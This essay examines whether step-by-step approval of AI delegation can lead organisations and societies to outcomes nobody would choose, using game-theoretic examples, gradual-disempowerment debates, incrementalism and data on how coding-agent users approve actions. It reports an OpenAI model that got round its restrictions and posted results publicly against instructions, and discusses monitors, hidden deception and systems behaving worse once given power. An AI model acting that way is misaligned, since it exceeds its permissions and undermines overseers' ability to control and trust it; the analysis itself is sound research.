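The philosopher L. A. Paul's work on *transformative experience* raises a difficulty for the earlier self too. *Effective Altruism and Transformative Experience* (2021) describes such an experience as one that teaches people something they could learn only by having it, and that changes a core belief, value or practice. Becoming a parent is the standard example, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* also gives falling in love. People can't know beforehand what parenthood will be like for them, and afterwards many prefer to have had the particular child they had. Their views about which preferences they *should* have may also change,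 so asking which preferences they want to have doesn't settle the matter.

Organisations already at level 10 may not be able to help an overseer who is unsure about it. According to the summary of an interview with Paul on the podcast Mindscape, people who have made such a choice can't tell us whether it is good from the standpoint of those who haven't. Paul suggests that people ask themselves instead whether they want to discover what the new life would be like. That may be a good enough reason for a private user to try an assistant, but a hospital could hardly give it to patients as a reason for using one.

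Paul's examples also differ from the ladder. People usually recognise having a child as a momentous decision, but an overseer could change just as much over ten approvals without any one of them seeming momentous.

An overseer could also require their earlier and later selves to agree. This gives a sensible result for the overseer with the moving target. Whether at level 0 or level 10, they prefer levels 1, 2 and 3 to level 0, so both selves would accept a climb that stopped at one of those levels. The earlier self would veto level 5 and everything above it.

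In other cases the two selves agree on nothing, as when one Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories and the other wants it always to show them. Carroll and colleagues compared eight standards for handling changing preferences, including one that rewards influence only when it is unambiguously desirable. All of them either led to undesirable influence or were so cautious that under them the AI system should do nothing in many situations. Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people help one another acceptably without a theory of how to weigh past and future selves.

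Elster would also want to know how the later preference came about. He distinguishes adaptive preferences from *character planning*, in which people consciously set out to want something less because they can't have it. An overseer might decide, after considering the risks, to stop caring whether staff can do the purchasing by hand. Another might stop caring because nobody there remembers how. Both could be equally content at level 10, but only the first chose to change. Someone would need records from the time of the change to tell them apart, because the second overseer might sincerely give the same reasons afterwards.

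According to Breakey, in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight*, few commentators are willing to dismiss adaptive preferences entirely. So the second overseer's contentment could be a reason not to force the organisation back to level 0, even if the original overseer was right that it should never have gone to level 10.

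## The view that the trouble arises between many approvers

When other people are also giving approvals, an overseer who never changes and whose preferences never loop can still help bring about an outcome they would reject. In the 1950s, a passenger train was the only way to reach Ithaca, New York, in every season and all weather. It was slow and uncomfortable, so many people went by car, bus or plane when they could. The railway earned too little from the line and closed it in May 1959, to the dismay of its commuters. Futility Closet's *A Closed Road* (2016) recounts how the Cornell economist Alfred Kahn used the case in *The tyranny of small decisions* (1966). Each traveller had decided only how to make the next trip. Kahn argued that if a hundred consumers each make a small choice and the market turns those choices into a large change, it doesn't follow that they would have voted for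 that change.

Bank customers could do the same with AI. They might let an agent handle their small questions because it answers at once, and the bank might then close its staffed phone line. A customer with a serious problem would have no person to call, although no customer had decided to give that up.

But dismay is weak evidence of what people would have chosen. The Ithaca commuters might also have voted against keeping the railway if the ballot had listed what it would cost them.

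### Ten firms that each come out ahead

Suppose ten firms trade with one another, and each can let an AI system negotiate its contracts without any staff reading them. A firm that does this gains 3 points. But it also makes the market faster and harder for people to follow, which takes 1 point from each of the ten firms, including itself.

Each firm therefore gains 2 points by delegating, whatever the others do. When the first firm delegates, it gains 2 points and the other nine lose 1 each. Once three firms have delegated, those three are back to 0 points. Once a fourth delegates, every firm is worse off than if nobody had delegated, but each remaining firm still gains 2 points by delegating. When all ten have delegated, each has 3 − 10 = −7 points.

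The ten overseers have calculated correctly, and their preferences are transitive. It would not help much if one of them reviewed its whole series of approvals instead of the latest one. That overseer would see that it had fallen from 0 to −7, but if it alone withdrew its delegation, it would fall further, to −9. An overseer that had decided at the start never to delegate would also be at −9.

A single owner of all ten firms would refuse the first step because the total loss of 10 exceeds the gain of 3. The case therefore differs from Andreou's united collective, which can ruin itself without any conflict of interest.

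Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, analyse a model with the same structure, in which the harm comes from lost sales. A firm that replaces a worker with AI saves an amount s. The worker then has less to spend, so the firms in that sector together lose sales worth ℓ. If N firms share the sector's sales equally, each loses only ℓ/N. A firm therefore gains from replacing a worker whenever s is greater than ℓ/N, although the firms as a group gain only if s is greater than ℓ.

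If s is 3, ℓ is 10, N is 10 and every task is equally easy to automate, the model gives exactly the numbers above. The result depends heavily on the number of firms. With three firms, each would bear about 3.3 points of the loss, more than the saving of 3, so none would automate. With four, each would bear 2.5 points, so all of them would. If cheaper AI raised the saving from 3 to 6, even two firms would both automate, and each would end up 4 points worse off.

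Firms that foresee the outcome still automate, because automating is profitable whatever their rivals do. Owners and workers both lose, since the workers lose their wages. Of the six policies that Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas compare, only a tax on automation makes firms choose the level that is best for them jointly. A voluntary agreement would fail because each firm would do better by breaking it.

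The result is less bleak if tasks differ in difficulty. Firms then stop automating at some point, but with the model's illustrative numbers, firms in a highly competitive market still automate twice as much as would be best for them together. The basic version also holds wages fixed and assumes that owners spend nothing on the sector's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax both assumptions and still find too much automation. For a series of approvals, a more important simplification is that the firms choose only once and at the same time. Real firms deal with each other for years, and a few of them might hold back together by threatening to automate more if any of them did.

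### Three directors with consistent rankings

The firms get into trouble because each decides alone, but a board that votes on every step can too. Suppose a company's current arrangement is S, and three others are possible, T, U and V, each of which gives its AI system more authority than the one before. The company's three directors rank the four arrangements differently, and a proposal passes if two of them support it.

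| Director | Ranking, best first | Move from S to T | Move from T to U | Move from U to V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | T, S, V, U | for | against | for |
| Ben | U, T, S, V | for | for | against |
| Carla | S, V, U, T | against | for | for |

Every move passes by two votes to one, so the company ends up at V, even though all three directors prefer S to V.

Each director has transitive preferences, but the majority's preferences form a cycle because a different pair of directors makes up the majority on each vote. No director can fairly blame the others, since each voted for two of the three moves.

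Looking ahead would help the directors if a refusal ended the series. They could predict that a majority at U would go on to V, so approving the next move at T would mean ending up at V. Ana and Ben both prefer T to V, so they would refuse, and the company would stop at T. Carla would be unhappy, because T is her last choice, but no other arrangement would be better for everybody.

If there are three meetings and the staff can resubmit whatever the board refuses, foresight does not protect the board, just as it did not protect the single overseer with ten meetings. A majority will approve whatever move comes up at the last meeting. At the first meeting, approving therefore means finishing at V, and refusing means finishing at U. Ana and Carla prefer V to U, so they vote for the first move knowing that it leads to V. They do so even though Carla likes T least and both would rather stay at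 S.

These rankings are rather unusual for a ladder of autonomy. Ana likes T best and U least, even though V is further from T than U is. Suppose instead that three directors have favourite levels 2, 4 and 9 on the original ladder, and that each likes a level less the further it is from their favourite in either direction. Two of the three will approve every step up to level 4, and two will reject the step to level 5. Stepwise voting therefore stops at level 4, the middle director's favourite, which no other level can beat in a direct vote.

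A majority vote on each step can work well if the directors disagree only about how far delegation should go. But delegations usually differ in other ways too, such as which tasks the system does, who supplies it and who can switch it off.

### Almost anywhere, one vote at a time

The political scientist Richard McKelvey showed how much those extra dimensions matter in *Intransitivities in multidimensional voting models and some implications for agenda control* (1976). He considered voters who each have an ideal policy and prefer proposals closer to it. With two or more dimensions, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other, unless the voters' ideals happen to balance around a single central point. Someone who controls the *agenda*, meaning which proposals come up and in what order, can then in principle lead the group to any policy they like.

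McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) extended the result to a much wider range of preferences. They need only be continuous, which roughly means that a tiny change in a policy never causes a sudden jump in how much someone likes it, and no two voters' preferences may coincide locally. An agenda can then reach virtually any point, "even Pareto dominated points", which are outcomes that everybody likes less than some other available one. V was such an outcome for the three directors.

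A path of this kind is easy to construct. Suppose three departments share 90 hours a week of staff time for checking their AI systems, and each gets 30. Each department wants as many hours as possible for its own system and doesn't care about the others.

| Proposal | Department A | Department B | Department C | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 | 30 | 30 | 90 |
| After the first vote | 40 | 40 | 0 | 80 |
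| After the second vote | 50 | 0 | 10 | 60 |
| After the third vote | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

Each proposal gives two departments 10 more hours of checking, so it passes. After three votes, every department has less than it started with, and the company's total has fallen by two thirds.

In a real meeting, somebody would probably ask where the other 60 hours had gone. McKelvey proved that bad paths nearly always exist, not that committees tend to follow them. In *Limits on Agenda Control*, Feld, Grofman and Miller found that moving a vote towards the centre of the voters' ideals is much easier than moving it away, and concluded that plausible agendas will probably end in the central area. Reaching an outcome far from the centre takes a carefully chosen sequence of proposals, and therefore someone who wants to reach it.

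This is somewhat reassuring for a board whose proposals come from many people with different aims, but less so if they all come from the team that runs the AI system or the company that sells it.

Requiring unanimity would block all these paths. If every step had to improve the outcome for every voter, voters with transitive preferences would all end up better off than they started. Carla would have stopped the directors at S, and department C would have kept its 30 hours. But a single member could also block a delegation that helped everyone else a great deal.

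### When an approval changes who decides next

In these examples the same people vote throughout, but some delegations change who decides. For example, if an IT department runs a new AI system, it may also get the final say over what the system does next.

In *Dynamics and Stability of Constitutions, Coalitions, and Clubs*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2012) study collective decisions in which today's choice determines who has power tomorrow. They assume that preferences don't form cycles, and ask which arrangements will last when people look ahead. They find that people may resist a beneficial change because of the further changes it would bring.

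Suppose a purchasing manager decides whether to move from level 0, where staff choose the suppliers, to level 1, where an AI system chooses them. At level 1, the IT department would decide whether to move to level 2, where the system also signs the contracts. The manager likes level 1 best and level 2 least. The IT department likes level 2 best and level 0 least.

A short-sighted manager approves level 1, and IT then moves the company to level 2, which the manager likes less than level 0. A far-sighted manager anticipates this and refuses, so the company stays at level 0, although both the manager and IT would have preferred level 1. IT could promise to stop at level 1, but it would have no reason to keep that promise once it had the power to go further.

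Acemoglu and colleagues also find that an arrangement can be stable because the alternatives are unstable. Suppose the company that supplies the system would control the decisions at level 2, and would then move to a level 3 that the IT department likes less than level 1. IT would refuse level 2 for the same reason that the manager refused level 1. The manager can now approve level 1, because IT would stop there.

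An overseer who considers only what a system would do at the next level will miss all of this. They also need to know who would decide on the proposal after that. The written rules may not show who that is, because a department can gain influence by being the only one that still understands the work.

However, this reasoning depends on predicting those later decision-makers' choices accurately. If the IT department would have been content with level 1, the manager has given up a useful delegation unnecessarily.

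### A whole society of approvers

Kulveit and colleagues apply this kind of reasoning to whole societies, where the approvers include firms, governments, voters and audiences. They start from the claim that economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well. People steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy. But the systems have also needed human labour and thought to function, and Kulveit and colleagues think this need is much of the reason they have kept serving people. The need is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

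In the United States, about 60 per cent of national income has gone to workers for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of the economy. Firms pay wages, and people spend them on what they want, which gives other firms a reason to supply it. If AI systems did most of the work, people would earn less in wages, and firms would have less reason to produce what people want. A firm that insisted on close human oversight might also lose business to one that didn't.

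Expectations can speed this up. If a company expects AI to take over its accounts in five years, it has little reason to train accountants now, and students have little reason to enter the profession. By then, fewer people can do the job, so handing it to AI looks even more sensible.

Culture has also depended on people. A belief that ruins the people who hold it tends to die out with their community. If AI systems could produce and spread ideas without much human help, a harmful ideology could last longer and do more damage.

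Governments need people to pay taxes, staff offices and serve in the army, which gives rulers some reason to educate and listen to them. Soldiers and officials can also refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a state that lives on the profits of AI with *rentier states*, which get much of their income from sources such as oil and so depend less on their citizens. The comparison supports a tendency at most, since Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, though it was already one when it found the oil.

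These changes can reinforce one another. A company that grows rich by replacing workers can spend some of the money lobbying for laws that make replacing them easier. A remedy can also backfire by moving the problem from the economy to politics. If a government taxes AI companies and pays every citizen an income, people have money again, but they now rely for it on a state that no longer needs them.

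All this could happen even if every approver got the service they asked for. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think making individual systems do what their designers intend won't be enough to prevent the outcome, and they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preventing it. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more a limit costs, the more people gain by getting round it.

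*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes another way governments could lose the ability to reverse course. A visible crisis takes money and skilled people away from work on slower problems. An analyst who should be forecasting the next decade's risks spends the year on emergencies and eventually leaves. With fewer such people, human judgement looks slow and poor, so the next delegation to AI looks rational. In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity falls too low to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 with the usual remedies, such as formal procedures for contesting decisions. These figures follow from the model's assumptions and aren't forecasts based on measurements of real institutions.

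Much the same is true of gradual disempowerment as a whole. The argument rests on incentives and historical comparisons. Kulveit and colleagues say researchers still need to develop measures of human influence, such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI.

### Were people ever in control?

The economist Tyler Cowen called this argument one of the smarter ones he had seen, but he was far from convinced. In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), he asked when humans were ever in control. If they never were, it is hard to see what they could lose.

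The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replied in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* that no single group had to be in charge. He argued that people's combined decisions have still done the most to shape what happened, even though some people counted far more than others, because anyone who wanted power needed other people's cooperation. When a system failed them badly enough, people could eventually change or replace it. Mowshowitz shares some of Cowen's doubt. He thinks institutions often do a terrible job of giving people what they want, and get away with it because modern societies have so much to spare.

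The argument can hold despite this doubt, because it requires only that institutions would serve people worse if they no longer needed them, not that they have served people well. Kulveit and colleagues say they don't claim that present institutions are just or satisfy everyone. But the doubt still matters to how bad the outcome would be, because someone who already has almost no influence over the economy or the state has less to lose, and might reasonably accept a series of delegations that a more powerful person would reject.

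Cowen also expected many people to own AI systems, with plenty of checks and balances. He saw no real argument that they would collude against humans, and pointed out that Chinese and American systems seem unlikely to collude with each other.

Mowshowitz answered that nobody had said they would. The example of the ten firms supports him, since they reached −7 because they didn't collude. He also doubts that ownership would preserve control for long. An owner who makes an AI system wait for instructions may lose to one who lets it act freely, so owners may give up control one by one while remaining the legal owners. How fast that would happen depends on how much waiting disadvantages an owner, which probably varies a great deal between, say, stock trading and running a school.

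### Everyone, or everyone except a few?

Tom Davidson makes a more detailed objection in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. Even if wages disappeared, he argues, the income from AI would go to the people who owned the capital. They could have AI systems invest for them, and governments could tax any income the systems themselves earned. Davidson accepts that this could leave most people without power. But he doesn't see why it would disempower the few who run the leading companies and states, unless their AI systems were *misaligned*, meaning that the systems pursued aims their users didn't share.

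Those few people would also find it easier to coordinate than a whole society would, because they would deal with each other repeatedly and could ask truthful AI advisers where their choices were leading. The model of automation partly supports Davidson here, since three firms hold back where four do not. He guesses that everyone losing power despite well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

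But owning a great deal has not always been enough to keep power. Kulveit and colleagues cite England's landed aristocracy, which was in a strong position when the Industrial Revolution began but lost ground to entrepreneurs. High office can also become a formality. The British government still acts in the king's name, but the king doesn't decide what it does.

Who is right may not matter much for most of the people giving approvals. A bank customer, an office worker and a small firm would lose their influence whether power passed to AI systems or to a few dozen executives and officials, and few of them would endorse either result. The disagreement matters more for choosing a remedy, because limiting how much any one company may own would help against concentration but could leave the pressure on competing firms unchanged.

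Davidson also questions whether handing decisions to AI would be a loss. People can be selfish and incompetent, and well-aligned systems might make decisions that serve them better. Refusing to delegate to such systems could then be a grave mistake. Some overseers might accept this argument for endorsing the outcome, but it depends heavily on the systems being aligned with the people affected, not just with the company or ministry that runs them.

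### Would people resist?

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that scenarios like this one include only feedback that makes matters worse, and leave out conflict, organised opposition and the many ways people have changed the course of earlier technologies. He also points out that people act on what they expect. A rumour that a bank is about to fail can make it fail, because its customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, a widespread belief that AI is about to take away people's influence could set off a political conflict long before any system was capable of it.

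Kulveit and colleagues do consider whether people would notice and coordinate, and they describe forces that could make this harder, such as greater state influence over culture. But Jedlička is right that an account of steady decline needs to explain why opposition would keep failing. This may be partly because strikes and refusals work only while somebody needs the people who take part. If so, resistance would be most effective early, when the losses are small and the next delegation still looks harmless.

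Davidson thinks the slow pace is a reason for some optimism, because people would understand the problem much better once it had started and could use AI to help solve it. He therefore suggests leaving much of the work until then. This seems reasonable for harms that people can see and reverse. But all ten firms could have worked out the −7 before the first one delegated, and each would still have gained 2 points by going ahead.

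## The view that step-by-step approval is the safer method

Davidson advises leaving much of the work for later, which fits an older view of reform that small, separate decisions are safer than a plan for the whole series. A planner has to judge arrangements that nobody has lived with yet, and will probably misjudge some of them. An overseer who approves one delegation at a time can see what each one does and change course.

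The political scientist Charles Lindblom (1959) defended this view, known as incrementalism, in *The Science of "Muddling Through"*. He thought nobody knew enough about society to predict the effects of policies without making repeated mistakes. A wise policy-maker therefore expects each policy to achieve only some of its aims and to bring some unwelcome surprises. He gave four reasons why small successive changes keep those surprises from turning into serious, lasting mistakes. Past steps show what similar steps will probably do. No step depends on a prediction about the distant future, because another decision can soon follow. Each new step tests the predictions behind earlier ones. And the policy-maker can often correct an error fairly quickly.

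An office that lets an agent order stationery for a month, for example, will know something about its mistakes before letting it order furniture.

Lindblom also doubted that people know what they want before they start choosing. According to the University of Utah's *Muddling Through*, he contrasted a "root" method, which settles the goals first and then analyses policies, with a "branch" method that does both together. The overseer on the autonomy ladder starts with a preference between any two levels, but Lindblom would expect a real overseer to learn how much control an hour of saved work is worth by comparing arrangements they have tried.

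The philosopher Karl Popper made a similar case against redesigning whole societies from a blueprint. In a passage quoted by Econlib, his "piecemeal engineer" may have ideals for society as a whole but pursues them through small adjustments, because "we can learn only from our mistakes". This engineer carefully compares the results of each step with what they expected. Popper's method therefore requires more than stepwise approval does, since an overseer can approve ten delegations in a row without writing down what they expected from any of them.

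On this view, a detailed plan preserves the gaps in its author's knowledge. The blog Acquisition Talk applies Lindblom's argument to American military research, where officials have to estimate a new programme's lifetime cost, which requires them to forecast technologies, threats and even the economy. An overseer who fixes a limit on AI autonomy for the next ten years has a similar problem.

### What a trial is worth

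Suppose a proposed delegation has a 0.6 probability of gaining an organisation 10 points and a 0.4 probability of losing it 20. The expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2 points, so an organisation that fixed its plan on these figures would reject the delegation.

Now suppose the organisation can try the delegation first. The trial subtracts 1 point and shows which case holds. If the organisation can still cancel the delegation afterwards, it keeps it in the good case and cancels it in the bad one, so the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 1 = 5 points. If it can't cancel, it is committed to the delegation whatever it learns, and the expected value is −2 − 1 = −3 points, which is worse than refusing.

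A reversible trial is especially useful when nobody knows the probabilities. If p is the chance of the good case, trying the delegation is worth 10p − 1 points and approving it outright is worth 30p − 20, so the trial is the best choice for any p between 10 and 95 per cent. An overseer who can run a reversible trial needs only a very rough idea of the odds, but would have to know whether p is above two thirds if the only options were to approve or refuse outright.

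Defenders of plans can accept much of this. Quinn thought a plan still binds if it correctly anticipated the later facts, and the result of a trial may be one that nobody anticipated. A plan can also say when to hold trials. The incrementalist's disagreement is with an overseer who fixes a level in advance and keeps to it whatever the trials show. The incrementalist would let this overseer reconsider because the overseer now knows more. A believer in time-slice rationality would also allow it, but on the grounds that old plans carry no weight.

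Learning doesn't help with looping preferences, though, because an overseer who tried moving from level 6 to level 7 would find exactly what they expected and approve it. An incrementalist could reply that the overseer might revise those preferences after living with the results, at least if someone still compared the results with level 0.

Even without a loop, the 5 points depend on the error becoming visible in time, the organisation being able to reverse the step, and the overseer still being able to judge the result.

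### Releasing AI gradually

OpenAI defends the gradual release of its models, which it calls iterative deployment, in much the same way. *How we think about safety and alignment* (2025) explains that OpenAI once expected artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do any mental task at least as well as a person, to arrive in a single leap. In that case, developers could only practise for that moment, by treating current systems with more caution than they seemed to need, as OpenAI did when it initially withheld GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. The company now expects a series of increasingly useful systems, and thinks the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. Gradual release also gives society time to adapt.

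OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case where step-by-step approval worked. During limited, monitored internal use, a model that could work alone for very long periods sometimes got round its restrictions, which OpenAI's tests had not predicted. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions better, and added a monitor that follows a whole task and can pause it. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It then restored limited access.

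The evidence comes from OpenAI, which profits from releasing models, but it is still a good example of a trial exposing a problem that tests had missed. It doesn't support approving an agent's *actions* one at a time. OpenAI concluded that each action can look acceptable while the sequence leads to an outcome nobody would approve, so its new monitor follows the whole task.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect gradual adoption to happen largely by itself. They compare AI to electricity, which took decades to change the world. A system will have to prove itself in less important decisions, they argue, before anyone lets it make important ones. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it ignored traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of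 anything more important.

One of their real examples is a tool from the company Epic for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed very accurate in Epic's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two thirds of cases and swamped doctors with false alarms. It had learned to base its predictions partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which treat sepsis. Using the tool in hospitals exposed an error that the company's tests had missed, but it also put at risk any patient whose doctor relied on it.

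Narayanan and Kapoor don't want a person to approve everything an AI system does, because they expect that approach either to turn into rubber-stamping or to lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer periodic audits, monitoring that calls in a person when something looks wrong, and automatic stops.

### Refusal has costs too

An overseer who refuses ten proposals like the one in the example avoids about four failures, which would have lost 80 points in total, but also gives up about six successes worth 60 points in total. If the organisation can reverse each step, it could have tried all ten proposals and gained those 60 points while losing 10 on the trials.

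The losses from refusal are easy to overlook because the people who bear them often can't be identified. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026) cites resistance to self-driving cars, which it describes as safer than human drivers. If that is right, some people will die in crashes that a self-driving car would have avoided, and nobody will know which people. The paper also criticises bans on legal advice from AI. A ban may prevent some bad advice, but it can also leave a tenant who can't afford a lawyer with none.

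Governments can fail people by adopting AI too quickly or too slowly. Narayanan and Kapoor mention a New York City chatbot, evidently released without enough testing, that told businesses to break the law. But they also note that people already ask chatbots about taxes and welfare because the rules are so complicated, while governments have been slow to offer such help. An agency's caution doesn't stop people from delegating these questions to AI, and it may leave them using a system the agency doesn't control.

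There is also the question of who bears the burden of proof. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2026) argues that restrictions need a stronger justification if they rest on harms that have not yet been demonstrated, and that limits on what companies may release can cut off the public in order to stop a few malicious users. Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, worries about the opposite mistake. Fortune (2025) reported that he accused the company of subtly biasing the debate towards release unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger.

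The example suggests that the burden of proof should depend on whether the organisation can reverse a delegation. If it can, a 10 per cent chance of success is enough to justify a trial, and demanding proof of safety first would prevent many good delegations. If it can't, someone should have to show that the chance of success is above two thirds. Kapoor and Narayanan's concern about liberty also has less force when an organisation limits its own delegations, because it isn't restricting anybody else.

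### If errors stay hidden

If the trial exposes only half of the bad delegations but raises no false alarms, and the organisation keeps everything that passes, the value of the trial falls from 5 points to 0.6 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 − 1 = 1. If the trial exposes fewer than 37.5 per cent of bad delegations, the organisation would do better to refuse.

How quickly errors appear depends on the field. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast self-driving cars with social media. When a self-driving car crashes, people can usually trace the harm to the product, and the company's reputation suffers at once. The possible harms of social media feeds are much harder to attribute, and researchers still disagree about them. Loss of control may often resemble the social media case, since an office can lose its ability to do the purchasing by hand without any visible failure.

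A trial can also look successful because the harm falls on somebody else. Any of the ten competing firms that tried automated negotiation would record a gain, because its results would not include the losses to the other nine.

An incrementalist can answer that this calls for better evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make reducing uncertainty a policy goal in itself, and they support duties to report harmful incidents and legal protection for whistleblowers. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025) likewise recommends reacting quickly to unforeseen effects over "the false comfort of prediction". Long-term planners also need good measurements, because they can't tell whether they have reached a limit on lost control unless someone measures how much has been lost.

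That answer is weaker if a system behaves well in early trials and badly once it has more power. If every bad system passed the trial, an overseer who relied on the result would lose an average of 3 points. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that researchers have already observed some deception in leading models but regard it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a system's internal workings, use other AI systems to detect deception, and add safeguards that don't depend on the system's honesty. These are good reasons to expect better trials, but an overseer still has to decide whether a particular trial is good enough.

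Experience with one system may also be a poor guide to the next. OpenAI said in 2025 that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for future ones. Narayanan (2026), in *What will be left for us to work on?*, defends his framework "unless and until" some future discontinuity, such as AI systems that improve themselves by automating AI research. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it, and his group plans to test regularly for early warnings. If it happened, a long record of successful small steps might be little help in predicting whether the next one would succeed.

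### If there is no way back

Before considering any of the ladder's levels, an incrementalist would object to its rule against moving down, because that rule prevents any approval from being a trial. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend designing AI systems so that people can reverse the changes they make.

Reversal needn't be perfect. If going back in the bad case loses r points, including any damage already done, the trial is worth 5 − 0.4r, which is better than refusing as long as r is below 12.5. An organisation could lose more than half of the 20 points at stake and still be right to run the trial.

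This helps explain why Narayanan and Kapoor emphasise *resilience*, the capacity to deal with harm when it comes. A hospital that keeps paper forms, for example, can recover faster from a failed scheduling system. Such preparations reduce r and also help if the failure has nothing to do with AI.

But r, the loss from undoing a trial, can grow over a series. Suppose each delegation that the organisation keeps adds 2 points to r for the next trial, because fewer staff can take the work back. After six such delegations, another trial is worth only 5 − 0.4 × 12 = 0.2 points, and after seven it is worth −0.6. An overseer who still uses the value of r from the first trial will wrongly think each step is as easy to reverse as the last.

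Even a small trial can have effects that nobody can undo. While using its long-running model internally, OpenAI told it to post some research results only to Slack, a workplace messaging service. The model also submitted them to a contest on a public code site. OpenAI quickly withdrew the submission, but other people had already used the method, a useful technique for training small language models, and six later record-setting entries in the contest cited it. If the model had published customers' medical records instead, withdrawing them would have done little to undo the harm.

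An incrementalist can treat irreversible steps differently without giving up the method. OpenAI suggests it might restrict a riskier model to trusted users or a controlled setting, or release tools the model developed instead of the model itself. Each option allows some learning without full exposure. If no such option exists, the incrementalist cannot run a trial first, and the original calculation applies.

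### If the overseer loses the ability to judge

If staff recognise 90 per cent of the delegations that go badly, a reversible trial is worth 4.2 points. If they later lose practice and recognise only 30 per cent, it is worth −0.6 points. Things would appear to be improving in the organisation's records, because staff would reject 12 per cent of the delegations they tried instead of 36 per cent.

Narayanan and Kapoor answer this worry by predicting that a growing share of human work will consist of controlling AI, much as factory workers came to supervise the machines that took over manual labour. People who did this every day would get plenty of practice. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect firms to be wary of giving up too much control, because poorly controlled AI would make too many mistakes to be good business.

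But someone who has only supervised a purchasing agent, and never done the purchasing, may not recognize a good price. The commercial incentive also covers only mistakes that cost the firm money, so it would not have stopped the ten firms.

Popper's philosophy suggests relying on more than the overseer's judgement. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he wanted the people and institutions of an open society to have the critical spirit of natural science. Customers, journalists and rival firms may notice a failure that the overseer has come to accept. This outside scrutiny works better for a public agency that publishes its results than for a company that keeps them private.

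Lindblom's own account makes the problem harder, because he expected people's goals to keep changing as they made policy. He saw this as normal, but an overseer whose goals keep changing may never find a result they would call a mistake. Popper's comparison of expected and actual results offers some protection if someone records the expectations. An overseer at level 6 who reads what they hoped for at level 2 may still prefer level 6, but they can see that their standards have changed.

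## How closely people check what they approve

An overseer who writes down what they hope a delegation will achieve still has to check what it does. The self-torturer tries the settings every week and knows what he is accepting. If real overseers barely read what they approve, their mistakes may have little to do with puzzles like his, which assume a careful chooser, and they won't learn much from one step to the next.

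Most of the evidence comes from programmers who use coding agents, which write software, run commands and change files. Until August 2026, Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, asked users by default before it ran a command or changed a file. A user who says yes to a request approves a single action, while turning the requests off is a delegation.

### Nearly every request gets a yes

Users accepted 93 per cent of these requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering post about a system that checks actions automatically. A later Anthropic post, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), puts the figure at 97 per cent.

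People can approve nearly every request and still be reading carefully. If 97 of every 100 requests are harmless, someone who judges them all correctly will approve 97. To find out whether people are reading the requests, a researcher has to include one they should refuse.

Anthropic tested how closely people check what they approve by hiring 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one approval request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent when the command came early in a session and about 5 per cent when it came after 50 or more other requests.

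Each tester saw just one dangerous command, so the drop comes from comparing different people rather than watching the same people tire. The testers might also have read more carefully if their own files had been at risk. And Anthropic was making the case for its own product, an automatic check called auto mode, which blocked 89 per cent of the same commands. The post announced that auto mode would become the default for individual and team subscribers.

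Data from real sessions partly supports the company's case. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3 per cent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. But users weren't assigned to a mode at random, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

### From approving to watching

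People who approve an agent's actions quickly may still be supervising it, and the best data for this reading are in Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). People with fewer than 50 sessions of experience let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the figure is over 40 per cent. But experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9 per cent of its turns, compared with 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. (A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted.) Anthropic thinks these users have moved from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when something goes wrong.

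Half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds, so there is often little to watch. But the cutoff for the longest one in a thousand turns rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. Some users do other things while they wait. One person interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked in the background.

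Interruptions are also an imperfect sign of vigilance. In Anthropic's sample, 32 per cent of them supplied missing technical context or a correction, 17 per cent happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and 7 per cent happened because the user already had enough help to go on alone. Experienced users may also interrupt more because they take on harder tasks. The data can't show how many actions users should have stopped but didn't.

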